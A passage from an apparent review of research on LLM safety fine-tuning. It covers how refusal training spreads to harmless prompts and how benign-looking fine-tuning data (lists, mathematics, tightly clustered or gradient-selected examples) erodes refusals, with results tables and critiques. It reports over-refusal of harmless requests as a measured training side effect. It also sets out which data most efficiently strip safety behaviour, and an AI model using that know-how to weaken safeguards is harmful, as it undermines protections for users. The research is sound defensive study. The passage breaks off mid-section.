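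Theorems 3 and 4 cover a firm that uses no safety data and instead keeps the new weights within a distance $\epsilon$ of the aligned weights $\theta_s$. By Theorem 3, the safety gap grows by at most $L_s\epsilon$, where $L_s$ is the maximum rate at which the safety loss can change nearby. This bound assumes the worst direction of movement, so it doesn't depend on whether the task data push the model towards or away from refusing, which the inner product of gradients measures. By Theorem 4, the capability gap falls by at least $\lVert g\rVert^2/(2L'_f)$, where $g$ is the task gradient at $\theta_s$ and $L'_f$ limits how quickly that gradient changes. The proof uses a step of length $\lVert g\rVert/L'_f$, but the theorem omits the condition that this length be at most $\epsilon$. If the step is longer than that, the same argument guarantees an improvement of only $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert/2$.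 In the experiments, staying close to the aligned weights kept the safety gap small, but the model learned less of its new task than it did with the penalty on safety data.

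## How refusal training spreads to harmless prompts

The first systematic evidence of this spread came from finished chat models. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on the safe XSTest questions. With its original system prompt (a standing instruction placed before every conversation), the model fully refused 38% of the questions and partly refused another 21.6%, compared with 6.4% and 2% for GPT-4. If words like "killing" had occurred mostly in harmful training prompts, Llama 2 might have learned to refuse because of the word alone. Röttger and colleagues couldn't check this because Meta had not published the training data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues made their own training data and varied the number of safety examples. They fine-tuned the first LLaMA model on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus 100 to 2,000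 harmful instructions with safe replies, most of them refusals. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the model much less harmful. With 2,000, it gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 safe XSTest questions, though it still answered general instructions. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

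Newer models behave the same way. When Lu and colleagues repeated this training with 1,000 refusals, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B refused over 90% of toxic prompts, but also more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled them.

Sensitivity to single words can't explain all of the XSTest results. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that placed an alarming act in a harmless setting, such as killing someone in a video game, and partly refused the remaining one. Its replies often mentioned the game, so it had detected the setting and refused anyway. Refusals also depend on the system prompt, since removing it cut full refusals across XSTest from 38% to 14% without any change to the weights.

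### What remains when the harm is taken out

Xue and colleagues extended the idea from alarming words to every harmless part of a harmful prompt. In one of their examples, a user wants help making a testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Making a video and asking for help are both harmless, but training can link them to refusal, just as it raised the toy model's weight on the office context.

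To test this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o turn harmful training prompts into harmless ones. GPT-4o first listed the harmless events in a prompt, then rewrote the prompt with as few changes as possible, keeping those events and removing the harm. They then gave the rewritten prompt to GPT-4o and repeated the extraction if it did not comply. These rewrites, which are complete requests, are the refusal triggers in the experiments. Some contain words that were not in the original prompts. In the filing-cabinet example, GPT-4o replaced "break into" with "access" and "steal" with "retrieve", and added "legally and securely".

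GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels of distance from the original. Level 1 is a paraphrase, Level 2 may drop one entity, event or action, and Level 3 may drop any number of them.

Xue and colleagues trained two models on harmful prompts with refusals. One was an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which refused very little beforehand. The other was Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which they put a few agreeable words before each refusal, so that the model would learn to refuse even after it had begun to comply. They trained each model on refusals only ($\alpha = 1$) and on a mixture that gave ordinary harmless examples most of the weight ($\alpha = 0.2$). Phrase matching gave these refusal rates, in per cent:

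| Test prompts | Llama 3, before | Refusals only | Mixture | Llama 2, before | Refusals only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 94.7 | 66.9 |
| Level 1 | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 94.4 | 66.1 |
| Level 2 | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 92.0 | 62.3 |
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 61.9 | 31.7 |

Training on a mixture of refusals and harmless examples is more informative than training on refusals only. After training on refusals only, Llama 3 refused 96% of even the most distant rewordings, so its results were almost the same as those of a model that refuses every prompt. After training on the mixture, the refusal rate depended more on how close the prompt was to the harmful original.

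Paraphrasing a trigger while keeping its content lowered Llama 3's refusal rate by less than one point, but dropping several elements lowered it by 26 points. This suggests that the model associated refusing with the situation in the prompt more than with particular words. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a paraphrase may keep important nouns such as "filing cabinet", and Level 3 prompts are often shorter and vaguer as well as less similar to the trigger.

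The Llama 2 results also need to be adjusted for the model's refusal rates before the new training, when it already refused triggers seven times as often as Level 3 prompts. Training on the mixture raised its refusal rate by 45 percentage points for triggers, 50 for Level 1, 47 for Level 2 and 29 for Level 3. By this measure, only Level 3, the most distant rewording, was affected less than the triggers.

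### Similarity inside the model

If refusals spread through similarity, the harmless prompts a model refuses should be closer to the triggers than those it answers. Xue and colleagues tested this in Llama 2, after training it only on refusals, using prompts from Koala, a collection of everyday requests from public dialogue data. For each prompt, they found the 5, 10, 15 or 20 triggers with the most similar representations. On average, refused prompts were closer to their nearest triggers than answered prompts were.

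The result agrees with the hypothesis, but refusal could be causing the similarity rather than resulting from it. Xue and colleagues took the representations from the end of the prompt, where the activations may already reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Two unrelated prompts could then look similar because the model is going to refuse both. A stronger test would measure similarity before refusal training and check whether it predicts which prompts the model later refuses.

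### Training on the triggers

The explanation suggests a remedy, which is to teach the model to answer the triggers. Xue and colleagues paired the harmful training prompts with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers and compared the result with the usual choice, about 22,000 examples from Alpaca. They tested the uncensored Llama 3 and an uncensored Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The first five rows give the percentage of harmless prompts refused, and the last three give the harmful compliance rate:

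| Test set | Llama 3, before | With Alpaca | With triggers | Qwen, before | With Alpaca | With triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 | 3.3 | 43.3 | 15.0 |
| JailbreakBench, harmless | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 0.8 |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 | 10.4 | 99.6 | 51.6 |
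| SORRY-Bench | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 90.7 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| JailbreakBench, harmful | 80.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 87.9 | 0.3 | 3.6 |

The 248 examples led to fewer refusals than Alpaca on every harmless set, and harmful compliance rose by at most 6.6 points. But the claim in the paper's text that the method brings refusals "below the baseline level" is too strong. In nine of the ten comparisons above, the model refused more harmless prompts than before training, and in the tenth, Qwen on GSM8K, both rates were zero. Over-refusal remained high on the harmless prompts that most resemble harmful ones. For example, Qwen refused 75% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, up from 6% before training.

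The paper's "Avg" column is also unreliable. Xue and colleagues define it as the mean of two averages, one for compliance with harmful prompts and one for refusals of harmless prompts, but the values for supervised fine-tuning are the sum of the two. Untrained Llama 3 has an "Avg" of 89.95 in one table and 70.72 in another, although its results on every test set are identical in both.

Refusals fell below the starting level in two cases with other training methods. When Llama 2 was trained with agreeable openings before the refusals, its refusal rate on JailbreakBench's harmless prompts fell from 56% to 39%. Llama 3's refusal rate on Koala fell from 5.0% to 4.4% after reinforcement learning. Llama 2's 56% starting rate is puzzling because the same model, before this training, refused only 4.9% of OR-Bench's hard subset, which Cui and colleagues built from prompts that several leading models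 had refused.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the remedy works because of closeness to the harmful prompts. Xue and colleagues replaced the triggers in Llama 3's training data with their own Level 2 or Level 3 rewordings. Refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% with the triggers to 54.6% with Level 2 and 60.3% with Level 3, slightly more than with Alpaca. Harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5% with Level 2 and 4.2% with Level 3. All three training sets come from the same harmful prompts, so they differ mainly in how close they are to those prompts.

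Surprisingly, training on Level 2 prompts gave much less protection against over-refusal. In the earlier test, the model refused these prompts almost as often as the triggers, which suggests that it treated the two sets as similar.

### Shared content or a general tendency to refuse

A model could refuse a harmless prompt because the prompt shares content with harmful training prompts, or because training has made the model more likely to refuse any prompt, whether or not it resembles the harmful ones.

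Some of the results in the table above look like general refusal. After training with Alpaca, Llama 3 refused 96% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems and 99% of the database queries. Xue and colleagues note that database commands such as "drop", "inject" and "execute" sound dangerous in other contexts, which may help explain the database refusals. But sums about everyday purchases have little to do with burglary or fraud. The model may have learned to answer prompts that look like Alpaca and refuse most others, since that rule fits its training data well. The rule would not fit the 248 triggers, which look like the harmful prompts but have helpful answers. This could explain why so few examples nearly eliminated refusals in mathematics, but Xue and colleagues did not test this explanation.

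A control run in a paper on a different subject measures general refusal more directly. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, studied whether a model behaves consistently when the same text reaches it divided into different tokens. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an aligned chat model, to respond to unusual divisions of a prompt as the original model responded to the normal one. Nobody wrote refusals for this run. The original model already refused harmful prompts, and its own outputs served as the training targets. Wolf and colleagues then tested 100 ordinary instructions and the 250 safe XSTest questions, all divided into tokens in the normal way:

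| Prompts used in training | Ordinary instructions refused | XSTest safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 6.5% |
| Harmless only | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Harmful only | 46.5% | 61.4% |
| Harmful and harmless | 2.8% | 9.7% |

Training on harmful prompts alone raised refusals by 43.5 points on ordinary instructions and 54.9 points on the XSTest lookalikes, which are harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. The increase on ordinary instructions was thus about four-fifths as large, even though they weren't chosen to resemble harmful prompts. Shared wording may account for the remaining 11 points, but the comparison is too rough to be sure. The XSTest prompts are questions, while ordinary instructions are often commands, like the harmful training prompts. Wolf and colleagues also found that their phrase matching missed different shares of refusals in different models, and they advise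 relying more on the order of the results than on the exact gaps. The harmful-only figures come from an early, shorter training run, but a model trained for the full length also refused more than a third of ordinary instructions.

Adding harmless prompts almost removed the effect, although more than a quarter of the training prompts were still harmful. OLMo could already tell most harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the harmless examples helped preserve that ability. Bianchi and colleagues started from a base model that had to learn the distinction. Their harmless examples kept the model answering ordinary instructions but didn't stop it from refusing harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

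The reinforcement learning results separate the two effects most clearly. Xue and colleagues used a rule to score Llama 3's own answers by whether they were harmful, and penalized the model for moving far from its original version. With Alpaca as the harmless data, the trained model refused no mathematics problems, 2.1% of database queries and 6.7% of Koala prompts, all close to the rates before training. But it refused 67% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts and 98.5% of OR-Bench's hard subset. A general tendency to refuse can't produce this pattern, so the resemblance to harmful prompts must matter here.

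Training on the triggers instead lowered the last two rates to 18% and 57.1%. It also reduced safety more than supervised fine-tuning did, raising harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench from 8.2% to 25.3%.

These experiments suggest that refusal training has two side effects, which call for different harmless examples. The first is a general tendency to refuse. Ordinary harmless examples can counteract it, though even 22,000 of them did not do so in Xue and colleagues' supervised runs. The second is over-refusal of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. This can persist after the general tendency has gone, and reducing it seems to require harmless examples with the same resemblance.

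Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones may share their subject. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, compared representations of harmful and harmless prompts in 11 categories of harm. They matched each pair in topic and sentence form, for example a plan to grow illegal cannabis and a plan to grow tomatoes. For each category, they calculated the average difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, then removed the component along the difference for all categories together. For some categories, adding the remainder to a model's activations for harmless Alpaca prompts made the model refuse.

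In Qwen2.5-7B, the component for hate, harassment and violence raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0% of cases. The component for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by 5.1 points and caused refusals in 7.1%. Refusals thus did not simply follow how harmful the model judged the prompts to be, and a model can have category-specific routes to refusal. But some of these components represent harmfulness as well as topic. Park and colleagues also changed activations directly instead of training the models, so their results don't show that refusal training creates these routes.

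### How the refusal itself affects the spread

The spread also depends on the answer that the model learns to give. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, kept the harmful prompts the same and changed only the replies. They split each reply into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They then fine-tuned base models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 from Alpaca. A language model judged whether the trained models really answered the safe XSTest questions, and it did not count partial refusals as answers:

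| Reply to harmful training prompts | Safe questions answered, Llama-3.1-8B | Safe questions answered, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then rationale | 39% | 49% |
| Refusal in the middle of the rationale | 58% | 57% |
| Rationale, then refusal | 60% | 60% |
| Refusal only | 48% | 56% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 75% |
| Rationale only, in general terms | 66% | 69% |
| Rationale only, naming the requested act | 80% | 83% |

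Removing the refusal statement raised the share of safe questions that Llama answered from 39% to 71%. The model trained on full replies refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the one trained on rationales gave instructions. Both refused to explain how to blow up a house. Across all the versions in the table, Llama and Mistral answered at most 8% of the prompts in two harmful test sets. Training on rationales alone slightly raised harmful compliance on one of these sets, from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral.

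The training prompts were the same throughout, so their overlap with the safe questions can't explain the differences. A standard apology fits any harmful request, and training on it makes the same few words more likely after many different prompts. A statement that counterfeiting is illegal fits far fewer requests, so the model's response has to depend on what the user asked for. This agrees with the earlier finding by Chen, Hao and colleagues that pairing harmless prompts with refusals makes their gradients more alike.

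The effect of the refusal's position fits the same account. A refusal in the model's first words can depend only on the prompt, whereas a refusal at the end also follows several sentences about a particular harm. The effect of adding a rationale after a bare refusal fits less well. Llama answered 48% of the safe questions after training on bare refusals but only 39% when a rationale followed, although adding one should reduce over-refusal if rationales tie the refusal to the details of a request. Kim and Kim also found that Mistral answered fewer safe questions when a rationale followed the refusal, so the benefit of a rationale seems to depend on what comes before it.

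## Does benign data that resembles harmful data do more damage?

Resemblance to harmful prompts helps explain over-refusal. The similarity hypothesis is that it also explains why benign fine-tuning weakens refusals. If so, most of the damage should come from the harmless examples closest to harmful data, and a firm could avoid most of it by leaving those examples out.

### Ranking harmless examples by similarity

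He et al. (2024) tested the hypothesis. They removed openly harmful examples and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, then ranked the remaining examples by their similarity to ten "harmful anchors", which are requests about illegal activities paired with harmful answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 top-ranked examples and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on 100 random ones.

Two methods were used to measure how similar benign examples are to harmful ones. Representation matching compares the model's representations at the last token of each answer. Gradient matching compares the examples' loss gradients, scaled to the same length. Gradient matching uses only the first ten tokens of the answer, which usually show whether a model is refusing or helping.

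Gradient matching also uses safe anchors, which are the same ten requests with safe answers, mostly refusals. If $g(z)$ is the gradient of a harmless example and $\bar g_{\text{harm}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average gradients of the two sets of anchors, the example's score is

$$\langle g(z), \bar g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z), \bar g_{\text{safe}}\rangle.$$

Before fine-tuning, the model fully complied with none of the AdvBench requests. Afterwards, a GPT-3.5 judge gave the worst grade to the following shares of replies, averaged over five runs:

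| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 chosen by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The 100 Alpaca examples chosen by either method, which included tips for staying motivated and saving money, did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful examples (65.8%). They also did more damage than the whole dataset, but that comparison isn't quite fair because the model made five passes over the small sets and one over the full set.

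The examples chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat also weakened the safety of other models, but by less. After training on the 100 Alpaca examples chosen by representation, Llama-3-8B had a harmful compliance rate of 57.0% and Gemma-7B had a rate of 49.3%, compared with 25.9% and 34.2% after training on random examples.

### Why the least similar examples also did damage

Without the safe anchors, gradient matching failed. The table shows harmful compliance after training on the 100 examples at each end of the ranking:

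| Anchors | Alpaca, most similar | Alpaca, least similar | Dolly, most similar | Dolly, least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 46.6% | 53.1% | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Harmful and safe | 66.5% | 3.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |

When He et al. ranked examples only by their similarity to harmful anchors, the least similar Alpaca examples did at least as much damage as the most similar ones, and the least similar Dolly examples did more. They suspected that another factor was involved but did not identify it.

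The formula suggests an explanation. The score equals $\langle g(z),\ \bar g_{\text{harm}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$, which estimates how much a step on $z$ raises the log-probability of the harmful answers relative to the refusals. Chen, Hao and colleagues studied the same change in the refusal margin, but with the opposite sign and for lookalike prompts instead of harmful ones. A model's choice between refusing and complying depends on this margin, and similarity to harmful answers accounts for only the harmful term, not the refusal term.

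Suppose a training step on one example lowers the log-probability of a harmful answer by 1 and that of the refusal by 4. A ranking based only on harmful anchors would place this example among the safest, but the step shifts the balance towards the harmful answer by 3. A step on another example might raise the log-probability of the harmful answer by 3 and that of the refusal by 5. The same ranking would place this example among the most dangerous, although it makes the model safer. Such cases could be common, because the gradients of a harmful answer and a refusal to the same request probably overlap a lot. Subtracting one gradient from the other removes the common part.

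The Alpaca results fit this account well. The Dolly results fit it less well, because the least similar examples still gave a rate of 17.5%, about twice the rate for random examples. However, the rates varied so much between runs that this difference could be due to chance.

### Lists and mathematics

The top-ranked examples had little to do with crime. When He and colleagues used anchors about illegal activities, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca examples ranked by gradient asked for a list. When they used hate speech anchors instead, 32 of the top 100 were mathematics or unit conversions.

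He and colleagues then tested the two formats without any similarity ranking. Training on 100 random list examples from Alpaca gave a harmful compliance rate of 39.4%, and 100 random mathematics examples gave 56.3%. Rewriting the answers as lists in the random examples that had given 13.0% raised the rate to 55.5%. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the list format itself causes an increase, because the prompts were the same and only the form of the answers changed. They suggest that training on lists may replace the apology at the start of a refusal with the first item of a list.

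Similarity itself predicted the damage less well. The average cosine between the gradients of harmless and harmful examples was close to zero in all three cases: 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and about −0.04 for random examples. GSM8K was less similar to the harmful data than the lists were, but 100 random GSM8K problems did as much damage (41.0%). Within GSM8K, the examples most similar to harmful data by representation matching did less damage (18.3%) than the least similar ones (47.3%).

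The result for mathematics has not held up in general. In the 138 fine-tunes by Cao and colleagues, mathematics data mostly left refusals intact.

### Changing the alignment data instead

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, kept the fine-tuning task the same and instead varied the data that had taught the model to refuse. If similarity matters, a model should lose its refusals faster when that data resembles the fine-tuning task.

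To control the alignment data, they trained the Llama-2-7B base model themselves on 52,000 ordinary conversations, together with harmful prompts and the replies that Llama-2-7B-Chat had given to them. From 7,774 such prompts they chose the 1,000 or 5,000 examples most similar to the later task, the same number of least similar ones, or a random set. Then they fine-tuned each model on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries. A classifier judged these shares of replies to HEx-PHI requests harmful:

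| Alignment examples | Later task | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 1,000 | Alpaca | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| 5,000 | SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 1,000 | SAMSum | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |

In every row, the model with the least similar alignment data was safer than the one with the most similar. The same was true for Llama-2-13B, two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-0.6B, which makes 18 out of 18 comparisons that used a harmless task and no added defence. The median difference was 5 percentage points. Chance could explain any one of these differences, but it is unlikely to explain 18 in the same direction. The tables have no error bars, but judging from the rates, the test set seems to have had about 300 requests, which would give a difference between two rates a standard error of about 4 points.

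The random sets fit the hypothesis less well. They should fall between the other two, as they did in all nine comparisons with SAMSum. With Alpaca, the random set was the worst of the three in six of nine comparisons, including the second row of the table. Something other than average similarity may therefore protect the models with the least similar data. It could be the variety of the examples, since Hsiung and colleagues' plots show a wider spread of similarity scores in those sets.

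For several models, the difference already existed before fine-tuning. Gemma-2-2B with 5,000 alignment examples started with average rates of 32.3% for the most similar data and 23.3% for the least similar, so the similar data had produced a less safe model from the start. Fine-tuning on Alpaca narrowed that 9-point difference to 8 points, and fine-tuning on SAMSum narrowed it to 5. Llama-2-7B is a cleaner test because its starting rates were almost equal.

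The abstract states that low similarity reduces harmfulness "by up to 10.33%" but doesn't give the comparison. Two results match this figure as differences in percentage points. One is for Llama-2-13B with 5,000 alignment examples and SAMSum (80.3% against 70.0%). The other is for Llama-2-7B with 5,000 alignment examples and Alpaca (27.7% against 17.3%), but in that run Hsiung and colleagues had also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Without those safety examples, the difference was 5 points. The two matching results are the largest differences for the two Llama models on harmless tasks. The largest overall is 20 points, for Gemma-2-2B with 1,000 alignment examples and SAMSum.

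The amount of alignment data mattered more than its similarity. With all 7,774 examples, Llama-2-7B had a harmfulness rate of 32.3% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower than with any of the 5,000-example subsets. Discarding the similar examples would therefore make the model less safe overall.

### Data that resemble each other

Hsiung and colleagues also selected benign data without using harmful anchors. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by representation, took 100 random examples from a cluster of list questions and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on them. The harmfulness rate was 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for the 100 examples most similar to harmful data. For Dolly, the figures were 68.7% and 52.3%. They concluded that similarity among the training examples does more damage than similarity to harmful data, because the model overfits to a narrow kind of example.

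A calculation shows how this could work. If 100 gradients of length 1 are unrelated, with an average cosine of 0 between pairs, they mostly cancel out and their average has length 0.10. If the average cosine is 0.5, their average has length 0.71, so the same number of examples pushes the weights about seven times as hard in one direction. Whether that weakens refusals still depends on the direction.

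However, the experiment doesn't show that tightness caused the damage. Hsiung and colleagues wanted to learn whether lists are harmful in themselves or only because they are so alike, but the Alpaca cluster they chose consisted of lists. A tight cluster of another kind, such as translations or one-word answers, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

### Similar answers or similar prompts?

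Neither paper isolates context overlap between prompts. Both compare examples using the representation at the last token of the answer, which can reflect the prompt as well as the answer's content, length and format. Most answers in Hsiung and colleagues' alignment data are refusals. An alignment example could count as similar to Alpaca because its refusal ends with a list of safe alternatives, even if the prompts have nothing in common.

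Gradient matching with two sets of anchors is even less informative about prompts. The harmful and safe anchors contain the same requests, so the subtraction removes much of their contribution and leaves mainly the difference between complying and refusing. The ranking therefore favours harmless examples whose answers push the model away from refusing, whatever the user asked. A test of prompt overlap would have to vary the prompts while keeping the form of the answers the same.

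### Avoiding the examples that conflict with safety

If similarity is the main cause, training on the least similar examples should be nearly harmless. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used the released model and two versions with extra refusal training, on 256 and about 10,000 examples. Each model then trained on 100 random Alpaca examples or on 100 "low-conflict" ones, whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful examples. The table shows harmful compliance on HEx-PHI:

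| Model | Before | Random | Low-conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% |
| With 256 refusals | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% |
| With 10,000 refusals | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% |

Choosing low-conflict examples reduced the damage in all three cases, by 29 points in the second. But compliance stayed above 52%, and low-conflict examples still raised it 65% to 86% as much as random ones did.

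Guo and colleagues describe these results in two ways. In the introduction, they write that low-conflict and random examples cause "comparable safety collapse", which they take to rule out gradient conflict as the primary cause. Where they present the results, they say that conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it. The figures support the second description, since 54% and 83% aren't comparable. They also write that high-conflict examples did similar damage, but their table gives no figures for those examples.

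Selecting outliers, harmless examples that are unusual for their dataset, also finds damaging subsets. Guo and colleagues tried a ranking from that line of work too. The low-conflict examples from this ranking did less damage than random ones in two models (66.7% and 61.8%) but more in the model with 10,000 refusals (70.6%).

Two features of the experiment may make selection look less effective than it can be. First, as Guo and colleagues describe it, the ranking in the table uses only harmful anchors, a version He and colleagues had found unreliable. Second, in the main runs, full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples lowered the released model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Training that does this much damage may well weaken refusals whatever the examples are. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, harmful compliance after 100 examples was only 2.4%, so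 the training method mattered much more than the choice of examples.

Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to changes in the model's last layers that almost any fine-tuning can cause.

### Retests on newer models

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, repeated the ranking with harmful and safe anchors on three newer models. They trained each one with LoRA on 1,000 examples and measured harmful compliance on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly worded harmful requests:

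| Model | Dataset | Before | Random | Most similar | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | 12.8% | 36.8% | 51.3% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Dolly | 12.8% | 37.0% | 79.3% | 55.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 11.0% | 26.3% | 28.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 11.0% | 21.5% | 75.8% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 9.5% | 26.3% | 37.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dolly | 9.5% | 26.8% | 72.5% | 46.5% |

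The most similar examples did more damage than the least similar ones in every row. With Alpaca, though, the effect was much smaller than on Llama 2, and on Llama-3.1-8B the most similar examples did barely more damage than random ones. With Dolly, both the most and the least similar examples did more damage than random ones in all three models. He et al. found the same pattern with Dolly, possibly because any ranking groups similar examples together, so both ends may contain the kind of tight group that Hsiung et al. found harmful.

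For each of the three models, Zhang and colleagues report the same HEx-PHI rate for random Alpaca and random Dolly examples, which looks like a copying error. The DirectHarm4 results don't have this problem.

A firm is more likely to filter a large dataset than to train on 100 or 1,000 chosen examples. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested filtering on Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples. They removed the fifth of the data with gradients most similar to those of 43,469 unsafe answers, then trained four models on the rest. For comparison, they removed a random fifth, or the fifth that ranked highest under He and colleagues' method. They tested the models with an automated attack that adds an optimised string of characters to each harmful request, so the rates don't show how often a model answers ordinary harmful requests:

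| Model | All data | Random fifth removed | He and colleagues' ranking | Reddy and colleagues' filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The filter helped every model, by 5 to 11 points, and over-refusal on OR-Bench hardly changed. The ranking by He and colleagues helped little. Surprisingly, the more successful filter uses only unsafe anchors, an approach that had failed for He and colleagues. It may work better because it uses the gradient of the whole answer instead of the first ten tokens, and compares each example with separate groups of unsafe answers instead of one overall average.

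The filter also removed about 40% of the examples from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two safety datasets in Tulu 3 that include many refusals of harmful requests. Refusals are the opposite of unsafe answers, so the harmful prompts probably account for much of the gradient similarity between these examples and the unsafe anchors. A filter with only unsafe anchors can therefore discard examples that teach a model to refuse.

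The filter removed 7.9% of one set of mathematics problems and 17.2% and 19.4% of two others, all below the overall rate of 20%, so mathematics did not stand out as dangerous in this dataset. Within the first set, the filter more often removed solutions containing code that had failed to run. Reddy and colleagues call such patterns suggestive because they did not train models with and without those examples.

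Examples can have similar gradients even when their text differs. Reddy and colleagues compared 6,000 programming examples that contain security flaws with 6,000 closely matched secure ones. Earlier research had found that training on the flawed code makes some models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In a Mistral model trained on the flawed code, a flawed example's gradient was closer than a secure one's to the gradients of the model's harmful answers 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model trained the same way, the figure was 60.4%, compared with 50% by chance. Because both models had already been trained on the flawed code, this result doesn't show that comparing gradients could have predicted the harm.

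Zhang and colleagues got the sharpest separation with a score designed to measure the answer. They defined a "compliance direction" as the average difference between a model's activations for harmful answers and for refusals. They then scored each example by how much further along this direction the activations for its answer were than those at the end of its prompt. Llama-3-8B complied with 91.0% of DirectHarm4 requests after training on the 1,000 highest-scoring Dolly examples, and with 2.0% after training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones, which was less than before fine-tuning.

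The high-scoring examples were mostly open questions and brainstorming with long answers, while the low-scoring ones were mostly classification and questions about a supplied text, with short answers. Answer length may therefore explain part of the result. A model that has learned to reply in one line can score as safe without refusing, because its answers contain too little to be harmful.

The subject of the prompt may still matter for some of the high-scoring examples. One asks how to trick a parent into thinking the user is too sick for school, a request a cautious model might refuse, but another only asks for views on parenting.

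## Training a model to answer harmless prompts it used to refuse

An aligned model would already have answered most of the prompts in Alpaca or Dolly. If the data also pair a harmless prompt that the model refuses with a helpful answer, the model has to unlearn that refusal. By Ren and Sutherland's decomposition, training on this pair should affect the model's other refusals more than training on an ordinary example would.

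Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this case directly in *Safety Offset Learning*. They argue that harmful fine-tuning and the damaging kind of benign fine-tuning both teach a model to answer prompts it would have refused. If they are right, filtering harmful content out of training data can miss benign data that weakens refusals.

### Size, transfer and shortcuts

The refusal-to-compliance transition is the change that training demands when it pairs a prompt the model would have refused with an answer. Its size is the gap between what the model does at first and what the training answer does. Wang and colleagues measure it in two ways. One is the share of training prompts that the model refuses before fine-tuning. The other is the refusal loss,

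$$L(x) = -\log p_{\theta_0}(r \mid x),$$

where $\theta_0$ are the weights before fine-tuning and $r$ is a fixed refusal sentence. A low loss means that the model is close to refusing. This measure can detect a leaning towards refusal even when the model ends up answering.

A model improves when it stops refusing harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The change is a problem if it transfers and the model also becomes more willing to answer harmful requests that it never saw in training. It might not transfer if the training prompts offer a shortcut, a surface feature that lets the model fit them without changing its behaviour on other prompts.

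### The same words in fixed and varied places

To find out whether size alone determines transfer, Wang and colleagues added sensitive words to ordinary harmless prompts and kept the original helpful answers. They added one, two or four words, and placed them at the start of the prompt, at the end, or scattered through it. For a given number of words, the words were the same in all three placements. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused the altered prompts before training, and its harmful compliance rate on AdvBench after 300 training steps:

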